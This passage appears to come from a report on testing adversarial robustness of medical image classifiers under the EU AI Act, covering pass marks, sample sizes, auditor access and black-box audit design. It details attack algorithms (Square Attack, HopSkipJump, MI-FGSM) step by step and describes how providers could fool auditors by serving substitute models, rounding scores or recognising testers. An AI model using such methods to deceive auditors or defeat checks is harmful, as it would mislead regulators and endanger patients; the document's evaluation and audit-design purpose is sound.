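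A test of sticker attacks needs a different rule. Nakagawa and colleagues divide the image into groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most $k$ groups, each within its own limit. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) proposes testing whether a classifier fails on an altered image that is still a plausible X-ray. This test is closer to what matters in a clinic, but plausibility is harder to measure than pixel distance.

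Changes can also occur together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that adversarial patches did more damage when the researchers added random noise, in tests of ten photograph classifiers on 5,000 images. The company could write separate claims for pixel changes, patches and rotations, and add claims for combinations that are likely to occur in use.

The size of the perturbation limit can also decide whether a model passes. Djilani and colleagues used TI-FGSM, an attack that prepares altered images on a substitute model, against a network trained to resist attacks. The attack succeeded on 2.30% of images at 4/255, 4.68% at 8/255 and 15.61% at 16/255. If the pass mark were a success rate of at most 5%, the network would pass at the two smaller limits and fail at the largest. The limit made little difference for one family of medical imaging models, for which *Beyond Attack Success Rate*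 (2026) reports black-box success rates between 75.5% and 79.0% across all limits from 2/255 to 32/255.

### The attacker's knowledge and query budget

The plan has to state whether the attacker sees only the label, "suspicious" or "clear", or also a score such as 0.83. Djilani and colleagues ran one attack of each kind, with 1,000 queries per image, on a network trained to resist attacks. SignFlip, which needs only the label, succeeded on 4.29% of images, while Square Attack, which uses the scores, succeeded on 16.05%. If the pass mark were a success rate of at most 5%, the choice of attacker would decide whether this network passed. The two attacks also differ in method, so access to scores may not explain the whole gap.

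An attacker may also have similar models to practise on. In the same study, BASES, an attack that uses a group of substitute models, succeeded on 1.26% of images against one strong network. The rate rose to 12.55% when the researchers added models that had been trained to resist attacks. The test plan should therefore state which other models and data the attacker has.

The query budget should reflect how many queries an attacker could make before someone notices, and how many are practical for a tester to run. Testing one attack on 400 images with 1,000 queries each takes 400,000 queries, or more than four and a half days at one query per second. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that the maximum number of queries strongly affects the results, especially on difficult images, but the effect varies between attacks. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the queries at a limit of 16/255, one attack's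 success rate rose from 32.67% to 37.79%, while another's rose from 13.76% to 14.05%.

A simple count gives every query the same weight. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) note in *Rewriting the Budget* that most existing attacks do the same, and they designed attacks for cases where some queries should count more than others. If the X-ray service blocked an account after ten "suspicious" results, for example, each of those would set an attacker back far more than a "clear" result. A limit on the weighted total would then be more realistic than a limit on the number of queries, but the tester would have to justify each query's weight.

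### The measure and the pass mark

The measure in the example is the attack success rate over correctly classified images. It counts a hidden disease and a false alarm equally, although hiding a disease is usually worse. Suppose the system correctly classifies 1,000 images, of which 100 are suspicious and 900 are clear. An attacker who hides the disease in 40 of the suspicious images and causes false alarms in 9 of the clear ones has a success rate of 4.9%. The system meets the 5% mark even though the attacker can hide 40% of the suspicious findings. A separate mark for each type of error would reveal this, but it would require testing more suspicious images.

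Choosing 5% is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and a standard could set the figure instead of leaving it to the provider. Tamponi and colleagues expect a lower tolerance where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. A lower tolerance protects patients better but requires a larger test, and perhaps few existing systems would meet it.

The plan also needs a rule for handling sampling error. The ISO/IEC draft compares the measured failure rate directly with the threshold, so a system with 4 failures in 100 tests would pass a 5% threshold. But with so few tests, the true failure rate could be almost 9%.

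### How many images the test needs

If an attack succeeds on $k$ of $n$ randomly drawn images, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit $p_u$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_u^{\,i}(1-p_u)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

If the true rate were $p_u$, a test would produce $k$ or fewer successes only 5% of the time. This $p_u$ is the Clopper–Pearson limit. It equals the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which a spreadsheet can calculate. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses the same form.

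The formula becomes simpler when the attack never succeeds. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect:

$$p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no successes in 100 images, the upper limit is 2.95%. To lower it to 1%, the tester needs 299 images without a success.

Two results for the X-ray classifier show why sample size matters:

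- *5 successes in 100 images.* The measured rate is 5%, but the upper limit is 10.2%. This does not support the claim. A system with a true rate of 8% would do this well or better in about 18% of tests.
- *12 successes in 400 images.* The measured rate is 3% and the upper limit is 4.8%. This supports the claim at 95% confidence.

A result that fails to support the claim refutes it at the same confidence level only if the one-sided lower limit is above 5%. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, and the tester can't tell whether the system meets the mark.

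| Images tested | Successes that support the claim | Inconclusive | Successes that refute the claim | Chance of support if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1–6 | 7 or more | 30% |
| 100 | 0–1 | 2–9 | 10 or more | 40% |
| 200 | 0–4 | 5–15 | 16 or more | 63% |
| 400 | 0–12 | 13–27 | 28 or more | 94% |

With 59 images, the smallest number that can support the claim, a system with a true rate of 2% would usually miss the pass mark through bad luck, so a company with a good system has a reason to pay for a larger test. The plan should also specify what happens after an inconclusive result. The product does not pass if the company has to prove its claim, but if an authority has to prove a breach, the result is not enough for it to act on.

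These calculations require independent trials from the same population. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes black-box tests of software agents in simulators, meets this condition by resetting the simulator to a fresh random state before each trial. For X-rays, the tester should draw one image per patient, since 400 images from 40 patients contain less information than 400 images from 400 patients. An attack that learns from one image how to alter the next also makes the trials dependent.

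Above all, the upper limit applies only to the attacks that the tester ran. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials with "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. Testing more images makes the estimate for an attack more precise but does not make the attack stronger. If SignFlip's 4.29% came from 5,000 X-rays, the upper limit would be about 4.8%, and a tester who ran nothing else would find the claim supported. But Square Attack succeeded on 16% of images on the same kind of network within the same budget. Mu and Lim (2025) add in *Get Global Guarantees* that models may rank differently by attack results than by true robustness, particularly if a developer trained one of them against a similar attack.

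### Why the plan must come before the results

The 5% chance of error holds for one test of a size fixed beforehand. Suppose the true success rate is exactly 5%, and the tester checks the results after 59, 100 and 200 images, stopping as soon as they support the claim. Each check has at most a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 8%, and more checks would raise it further.

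Choosing among versions has a larger effect. If the company tests ten versions, each with a true rate slightly above 5%, on 59 images each, the chance that at least one shows no successful attacks is about 39%. The company could then submit only that version. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on privacy guarantees for images, handles a similar problem by dividing the allowed error by 80, the number of tests. With ten versions, the same correction would raise the requirement from 59 images without a successful attack to 104. The paper also stresses that the guarantee depends on running fixed tests on unused data.

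The plan should fix the system version, the sampling method, the number of images, the attacks and their settings, and the pass rule. It should also cover details such as the random seed and what to do if the service stops responding. Otherwise, testers could rerun an attack until it gave the result they wanted, or exclude inconvenient images as technical errors.

Some statistical methods do let the tester look at results during the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating, after every trial, an upper limit on the probability that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. In its basic form, the method assumes independent samples from the conditions of actual use and a reliable way to decide whether a failure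 is new. It would not directly test the X-ray claim, because a known attack that succeeds often would no longer count as new. The company would need a similar method for the overall success rate.

### Combining several attacks image by image

A test should normally include more than one attack, because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, gives this as a reason for taking the worst result on each image.

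Suppose attack A breaks 12 of 400 X-rays, attack B breaks 11, and 3 images appear in both groups:

| | Images broken | Measured rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Attack B | 11 | 2.75% | below 4.8% |
| Either attack | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Each attack alone supports the claim, but the combined result is inconclusive. Averaging the two rates would hide this. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which introduced a software tool for combining attacks in this way, warns that even the highest rate of any single attack can understate the true error rate by almost 100 percentage points. For example, if twenty attacks each break a different 5% of the images, no single rate exceeds 5%, but every image is vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends reporting results per image, partly to avoid confusing comparisons in which one system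 looks better against one attack and worse against another.

If A and B each use 1,000 queries, an attacker who tries both on an image needs up to 2,000, so the company could object that the combined result does not refute a claim about an attacker with 1,000. The plan can either split the budget between the attacks or state that each attack has its own 1,000. The example uses the second rule, which allows for an attacker who happens to choose the right method for each image. Removing an attack from the list can only reduce the number of broken images, which can help a system pass, so the tester should have to justify every omission.

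### Estimating rare failures

For some uses, a 5% attack success rate would be far too high. A pass mark of one in 100,000 would require testing about 300,000 images without a successful attack, or 300 million queries at 1,000 per image. Researchers are developing methods that estimate such small probabilities with fewer trials, but these rely on further assumptions.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate rare failure rates in stages, as multi-level splitting does. Their software converts each input into a list of numbers, and at each stage it keeps roughly the tenth of the inputs closest to known failures. They estimate that measuring a failure probability of one in 100,000 takes about 10 million trials by direct sampling and 100,000 by splitting. In a test with handwritten digits, their estimates of the failure rate averaged 0.40%, matching direct sampling, while an older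 method gave 0.96%. The method is most useful for failure rates much lower than 0.40%.

The method needs labelled examples of failures, and it works only if failures lie close together in the list-of-numbers representation. To support a safety claim, the company also needs an upper limit on the probability being estimated, but the method's mathematical guarantee gives only a lower limit, which could help to refute such a claim. The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times that probability.

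*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a language model fails by making failures more frequent, measuring them and extrapolating back to the original rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs and a scan that needs no labels, the method estimated rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. An error of that size can change whether a system meets its pass mark. The method also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to words or parts of words, so a tester who sees only the final text cannot apply it as described.

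Estimates of how often attacks succeed across a whole service also depend on how many of its users are attackers. Wang and colleagues multiply an attack's success rate by an assumed share of attackers. If one in 1,000 X-ray uploads came from an attacker with a 5% success rate, one upload in 20,000 would be a successful attack. If the share were one in 100,000, the figure would be one in two million, even though the classifier would be just as easy to fool. A pass mark for the whole service would therefore need evidence about the share of attackers, which no test of the classifier can provide.

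## Who runs the tests and what access they need

The X-ray company in the previous section could attack its own classifier with full access to the weights, while an outside assessor might have only a login to a web service. The AI Act regulates who carries out the conformity assessment (the legal procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements) and how much of the system an outsider may see.

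### Which systems need an outside assessor

Some systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The rules are in Article 43, which appears in its original wording on the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The 2026 amendment, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, rewrote the paragraph on regulated products. There are now three routes:

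- *Most Annex III systems, including recruitment and credit scoring.* The provider assesses its own system, without a notified body.
- *Biometric systems in Annex III.* The provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them, called common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes that role.
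- *Regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices.* The provider follows the procedure in the product law, which now also has to cover the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. They keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

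The X-ray software would probably go to a notified body, because AI in a regulated product normally counts as high-risk only if the product law requires outside assessment. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027 and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, a face-recognition company will need a notified body, while a credit-scoring company will assess itself with no finished robustness standard to follow.

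In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process, according to the legal text on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* page. The procedure does not require anyone else to attack the system before it goes on sale.

### When an outsider may see the weights

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives the procedure for notified bodies. A notified body starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It may tell the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It may access the trained model and its "relevant parameters" only if this is necessary and "all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted"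 and proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and trade-secret law still applies.

Annex VII explicitly makes access to the weights a last resort. Documentation comes first, and the annex mentions an API only as a way to reach the data sets, so testing through an interface is not explicitly the first step. The annex does not specify what access a notified body has for its own tests, but these will usually have to be black-box because access to the weights comes later in the procedure.

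A notified body may have more options than this order suggests. Annex VII does not stop it from telling the provider to run a white-box attack on the provider's own computers and hand over the results without the weights. It could also argue that black-box tests are insufficient whenever they find nothing, because a failed attack does not prove robustness. No authority or court has had to rule on this argument, because the requirements do not apply yet.

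Market surveillance authorities check systems that are already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give them full access to documentation and data. They can get the source code if they need it to assess conformity and if other testing and auditing has been exhausted or proved insufficient. A notified body must show that other methods were both exhausted and insufficient, so the authorities' condition is slightly easier to meet. However, Article 74 does not mention parameters, and source code without them would not be enough for a white-box attack.

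The EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) also lets these authorities inspect premises without notice, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and demand access to embedded software when they need it to assess compliance. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use the inspection and sampling powers remotely. For an online service, this presumably means an authority can open an ordinary customer account and attack the system without telling the provider.

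The 2026 amendment did not touch Annex VII or the access rules in Article 74, but it made three related changes:

- For regulated products, notified bodies now also follow the Annex VII rules on quality systems and surveillance. They can visit the provider's premises and run further tests after certification.
- The AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, now supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. It may order companies to provide access to these systems, and this power does not require it to exhaust other means first. But a recital bars the Office from using a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one, so it is unclear whether such an order could cover the weights.
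- A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one may not have the weights either. The original provider must now give it "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

### How much access a good audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than query access. A black-box auditor has to guess which of the countless possible inputs matter, and can't test an input filter separately from the model behind it. Many black-box attacks are also indirect versions of white-box attacks, which either estimate gradients from thousands of queries or are built on a different model in the hope that they carry over. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box audits find more problems even in a system that outsiders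 can only query. They accept that some black-box attacks are competitive, especially against language models, and that black-box and white-box attacks find different failures.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. The same training data and procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor who studies only the data and procedure cannot tell how the finished model behaves. Answers to queries are direct evidence of its behaviour, much as a crash test is for a car. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, cost less, and let auditors use one procedure for products with different designs. Cen and Alur agree that such tests are sometimes insufficient, for example because they reveal nothing about the developer's intentions.

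The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over how much access to require beyond the minimum. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for closer scrutiny, while Cen and Alur doubt that large-scale auditing can adapt to the internals of every system.

The access a robustness test needs depends on the claim. A successful white-box attack would not refute the X-ray company's claim, because gradients can lead to an altered image that an attacker with 1,000 queries would rarely find. A claim about the classifier itself, or about an attacker who has stolen the weights, does need a white-box test. White-box tests also help check black-box results. If white-box attacks succeed on 60% of the images and black-box attacks on 3%, the low figure depends on the limits of today's query attacks, and a better one could raise it quickly.

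Providers can limit the risks of white-box testing, which weakens the security objection to it. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor can run white-box methods while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In one version, the auditor writes the tests on a mock model and the provider runs them on the real one. Auditors could also work in secure rooms on the provider's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. They could be bound by confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing. Designing a safe interface is still an open problem because some intermediate results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

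Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) review further options from cryptography in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These proofs can require heavy computation and need the provider's cooperation. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

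### How a provider can distort a black-box test

Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. This is true only if the tester gets the same system as everyone else.

The simplest way for a provider to distort a test is to give the tester a different version of the model from the one it sells. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this kind of substitution in language-model services, where a provider can save money by secretly giving customers a compressed model or mixing in answers from a cheaper one. In a robustness test, the provider instead has an incentive to serve a more robust model, and could give the tester a hardened one that is too slow or too inaccurate to sell.

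Testers have some ways to detect a switch to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks whether the text that a service returns is as predictable as text from the advertised model should be. When a service answered 10% of requests with a substitute model, the check detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than $0.16. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. Ordinary settings, such as a default instruction to the model, make the check harder because they also change the text that an honest service returns. The method does not apply to image classifiers, for which a tester can resend fixed reference images and compare the scores.

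Rounding the output is harder to notice. Suppose a small change to an X-ray lowers its "suspicious" score from 0.8312 to 0.8307. A tester running a score-based attack can see that the change helped. If the service rounds both scores to 0.83, the tester sees no difference, although the classifier is just as easy to fool. A low query limit has a similar effect, because it stops a search that might have succeeded.

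A provider can also recognise the tester. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, without introducing systematic checks on advertisers. Attack tests are even easier to spot, because the tester sends hundreds of nearly identical images in a row. A provider could return the original image's label for every near-copy.

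Not all of these practices are dishonest. If every customer gets rounded scores and faces the same query limit, an attacker does too, so the test should include both restrictions. They distort the result when they apply only to the tester.

### Auditing a provider that may cheat

Most research on this problem concerns fairness audits, in which an auditor compares how often a system approves people from two groups. Godinot and colleagues show that a provider can pass such an audit with very little cheating. If the auditor splits 400 queries evenly between the groups, a provider whose gap in approval rates is 0.01 over the limit can pass by changing two answers.

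One defence is to include canaries, queries for which the auditor already has the true answer, for example from the provider's public service. Suppose the provider falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers, the audit contains $k$ canaries, and each canary goes unrecognised with probability $q$. The chance of catching the provider is then

$$1-\left(1-q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

With two false answers in 400 and 20 perfectly disguised canaries, this is only 9.5%.

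Canaries should work better in an attack test, because the tester can choose the answers that the provider would want to falsify. Suppose an attack succeeds on 28 of 400 X-rays, enough to refute the provider's 5% claim. The provider would have to hide 16 of those successes to get down to 12, which would support the claim. If it picks the 16 at random and the tester has already confirmed three of the 28 through a customer account, the tester has about a 93% chance of catching it. The tester can make this check only once the product is on sale, and has to rule out an innocent update as the reason for a changed answer.

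Such checks require secret test data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that a provider who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Public test data therefore gives no protection against a provider determined to cheat. Private labelled data helps, because falsified answers may match the labels suspiciously poorly, but a provider can still hide some unfairness.

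Godinot and colleagues propose an audit in which the provider first answers a large set of queries and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves only some of them, using a cryptographic method that conceals which ones. Since the provider does not know which answers the auditor will check, it has to falsify many more, which makes it easier to catch. This could work for robustness tests that use altered images the tester has prepared in advance on a substitute model, but it does not suit an ordinary query attack, in which each query depends on the previous answer. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) called practical manipulation-proof auditing an open question, and it still seems to be one for query attacks.

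### What to put in the access agreement

An assessor can prevent many of these problems by agreeing the terms of access before the test. For the X-ray classifier, the agreement could look like this:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release number and digital fingerprint of the weights and settings; no updates during the test |
| Reference images | 50 private images with recorded scores, resent at random times |
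| Query allowance | 800,000 queries (400 images, two attacks, 1,000 queries each), plus a reserve for technical faults, at ten per second |
| Output | Label and score, with as many decimals as customers get |
| Safeguards | List of all filters, query limits and account blocks; one run with them on and one with them off |
| Accounts | Ordinary customer accounts where possible |
| Further access | A gradient attack on the provider's servers if the black-box result is inconclusive |
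| Records | Full log of queries and answers; the tester may publish these terms |

The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It identifies the file but does not prove that the server is using it, so the tester also needs the reference images. Scores can vary slightly between machines, so the agreement should state how much variation is acceptable.

Running the attacks with safeguards on tests the system as sold, while running them with safeguards off shows how much of the protection comes from the classifier itself. If the service blocks the tester's account while safeguards are on, the block is a finding about the system, not a technical fault. The agreement should state how many new accounts the tester may then open, based on how many a real attacker could get.

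The agreement should set the conditions for further access in advance, to avoid a later dispute over whether the tester has exhausted other means. It should also allow its terms to be published because, as Casper and colleagues point out, readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. Finally, it needs a rule for failed identity checks. If the reference scores move outside the accepted range, the tester should discard every result since the last match and repeat that part of the test.

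## How black-box attacks on classifiers are run

Once the tester and the provider have agreed on access, the tester chooses an attack based mainly on what the system returns. A score-based attack needs a score for each class, while a decision-based attack needs only the label. In a transfer-based attack, the tester prepares the altered image on a different model and needs no answers from the target while doing so. All three methods were in use by 2019, and many newer attacks combine them.

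### Score-based attacks: Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, turned a simple random search into one of the standard black-box tests. The attacker tracks the margin between the score of the correct class $y$ and the best score of any other class:

$$L(x')=f_y(x')-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x').$$

The margin is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. The attack has four steps:

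1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each lighter or darker by the full perturbation budget.
2. Pick a square at a random position and shift all its pixels to the upper or lower limit, with one random choice per colour channel.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

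Each attempt uses one query. On an image 224 pixels wide, with the standard settings and a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels across to 3. Squares work well because many image networks process a picture through small square filters, and a square patch completely fills more of these filters than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at random positions, the attack needed 339 queries on average instead of 73.

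The average of 73 queries was for an undefended ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255. The attack succeeded on practically all of the 1,000 test images, half of them within 11 queries.

The search stalls when no square noticeably lowers the margin. This happens if the service rounds its scores, or if the image lies far from the decision boundary, where the model's label switches. A provider can also mislead the search on purpose. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested a defence called AAA, which adjusts the returned scores to point the attacker in the wrong direction. AAA protects only against score-based attacks, so a tester who ran only those could overestimate the system's robustness.

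### Decision-based attacks: HopSkipJump

When the service returns only a label, most small changes to an image reveal nothing, because the label stays the same. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, therefore start with an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original:

1. Mix random noise into the original image until the label changes.
2. Search between this noisy image and the original for the point where the label switches, halving the interval with each query.
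3. From that boundary point, try $B$ small random steps $u_1,\dots,u_B$. Record $\phi_b=1$ if step $b$ gives a wrong label and $\phi_b=-1$ if it gives the right one. With $\bar\phi$ as the average of these values, calculate
$$v=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b.$$
4. Move in the direction of $v$, which leads into the region of wrong labels. Halve the step if it overshoots, then return to step 2.

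Step 3 uses most of the queries. It takes 100 in the first round and $100\sqrt t$ in round $t$, so a limit of 1,000 queries allows only four or five rounds.

HopSkipJump produces a misclassified image almost at once, but at first the change is far too large. The attack then shrinks the change, and succeeds if it falls below the perturbation budget before the queries run out. On an undefended ResNet-50, the median change per pixel was 14.5 steps out of 255 after 1,000 queries, 4.3 after 5,000 and 1.8 after 20,000. With the X-ray company's limit of four steps, the attack would have failed on at least half of these images after 5,000 queries.

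Progress is much slower if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. In that case, the median change was still about 23 steps after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search can get stuck near a poor starting image. They stopped at 25,000 queries, when the distances on large photographs were still shrinking, so a longer run would have found closer adversarial examples.

### Transfer-based attacks: a substitute model

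Adversarial examples for one model often fool another model trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore borrow or train a substitute, attack it with full access to its gradients, and send the result to the target. A widely used method is MI-FGSM, a version of the gradient attacks named in the ISO/IEC draft. It repeats

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\|\nabla L(x_t)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

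Here $L$ is the substitute's error, $\alpha$ is the step size, and "clip" moves the image back inside the perturbation budget. The number $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over into each step, and this carry-over makes the result less specific to the substitute. Djilani and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 with $\mu=1$.

Testing the finished image on the target takes a single query. Most of the effort goes into the substitute, which needs suitable data and computing time. A public classifier of everyday photographs would be a poor substitute for an X-ray classifier, so the attacker would need X-rays and labels. Chistyakova and Pautov get the labels by querying the target itself, which adds to the number of queries.

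A transfer attack works poorly when the two models make different mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that very few adversarial examples transferred between networks with standard training and networks trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training.

Running more steps on the substitute doesn't reliably make an attack more successful. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, MI-FGSM worked best with ten steps and got worse with fifty. But on an undefended ResNet-50 at 16/255, Djilani and colleagues found that going from ten steps to fifty raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 88.79% to 93.79%. Zheng and colleagues could reverse the decline in their tests by adjusting the step size, so the number of steps is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the step size.

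### Square Attack on the X-ray classifier

The X-ray service returns a score, so the tester can use Square Attack. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the classifier correctly labels an X-ray "suspicious" with a score of 0.83, against 0.17 for "clear". The attack's initial stripes lower the "suspicious" score to 0.74. The next square raises it to 0.75, so the tester undoes that change. The one after that lowers it to 0.70, so the tester keeps it. At query 212 the score drops below 0.50 and the label changes to "clear", so the tester stops and records the number of queries.

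The tester does this for 400 correctly classified X-rays, with at most 10,000 queries each and a limit of 4/255. An image that breaks at query 212 counts as a success for every budget of 212 or more, so one run gives results for many budgets:

| Queries allowed per image | Images broken | Success rate | 95% upper limit | Result for a 5% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% | Supports the claim |
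| 1,000 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | Supports the claim |
| 5,000 | 22 | 5.5% | 7.8% | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 30 | 7.5% | 10.0% | Refutes the claim |

The classifier and images are the same in every row, yet a company could truthfully advertise a 1% success rate and a critic could truthfully report 7.5%. The critic's figure would not refute the company's claim, which is for an attacker limited to 1,000 queries. The perturbation budget matters just as much. At 8/255, the same attack might break 30 images, also 7.5%, within 1,000 queries. A reader who sees only "7.5%" can't tell whether the attacker needed many queries or a larger change to each image.

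Reading all four rows from one run can be misleading, because Square Attack normally sets how fast its squares shrink based on the total query budget. An attacker who plans for 1,000 queries switches to small squares much earlier than one who plans for 10,000, so the two could break different images. The tester should therefore judge the company's claim on a separate run planned for 1,000 queries and use the longer run to show the trend.

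Attacks with larger query budgets take longer because they use the full budget on every image they fail to get misclassified. At ten queries per second, the 370 such images in the last row take more than four days. A run limited to 1,000 queries per image would take about eleven hours.

### How current attacks compare

BlackboxBench, first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, compares 59 black-box attacks from 2017 to 2023. On undefended networks, attacks that use a substitute model to choose their queries performed best. MCG led when the target returned scores, and CISA led when it returned only labels. Square Attack was the best of the random searches. On an undefended ResNet-50, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of the images with a perturbation budget of 1/255, but all of them succeeded on at least 79% with a budget of 32/255.

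Djilani and colleagues focus on networks with strong defences. The table gives some of their results for 5,000 photographs at 4/255. Both defended networks had adversarial training, but Swin-L is much larger than the other and its training was more elaborate. LGV is a transfer attack that varies the substitute's weights. BASES and TREMBA combine substitutes with queries, and SignFlip uses only labels.

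| Attack | Queries to the target per image | Undefended ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 57.77% | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| LGV | 1 | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | about 20 | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | up to about 4,000 | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| SignFlip | up to 1,000 | 40% or less | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Square Attack | up to 1,000 | over 40% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
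| AutoAttack (mostly white-box) | full access | not listed | 43.84% | 25.98% |

An attack's success rate against undefended models is a poor guide to its success against defended ones. LGV has the highest success rate in the undefended column, at 90%, but on the defended ResNet-50 it succeeds only 2.92% of the time, less than a fifth as often as Square Attack. A laboratory that chose LGV for its undefended result would therefore pass the defended network under a 5% threshold. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled TREMBA's query budget, its success rate on the same network rose only to 5.24%, still below Square Attack's.

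Models that resisted white-box attacks mostly resisted black-box attacks too, with one exception. A combination of two networks did slightly better than Swin-L against AutoAttack, but BASES fooled it on 4.77% of images, almost four times as often as it fooled Swin-L. One of the two networks had only standard training, like the substitutes that BASES used. Djilani and colleagues think this similarity made the combination vulnerable.

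Attack success rates also depend on the defence. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that seven of nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25% against attackers who adapted to them. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers the success rate, while adding random noise to each query mainly makes the attack take longer. A system that adds noise could therefore pass a test limited to 1,000 queries and fail one that allows 10,000.

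### Why published success rates are hard to compare

SignFlip made the defended ResNet-50 misclassify only 4.29% of the images, but it succeeded more than 70% of the time against every defence that Zheng and colleagues tried, including adversarial training. Their attacker also had to produce a particular wrong label, which is normally harder. The results presumably differ because the networks and budgets were different.

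Even one paper can leave the budget unclear. Djilani and colleagues report that Square Attack's success rate drops from 79.04% on the undefended ResNet-50 to 16.06% on the defended one. Elsewhere they report a 79% success rate after raising the perturbation limit to 16/255 and doubling the queries. It is unclear which conditions produced the 79%, so the table gives only a lower bound for that entry.

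Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that many papers compare attackers with unequal resources. They took an older attack that had lost such a comparison, gave it the substitute models its rival had used, and overturned the rival's claim to be better. They classify attacks by four assumptions about the attacker:

- whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image;
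- whether the target returns a label, the top few scores or all scores;
- how closely the attacker's own data resemble the target's training data;
- how much of that data the attacker has.

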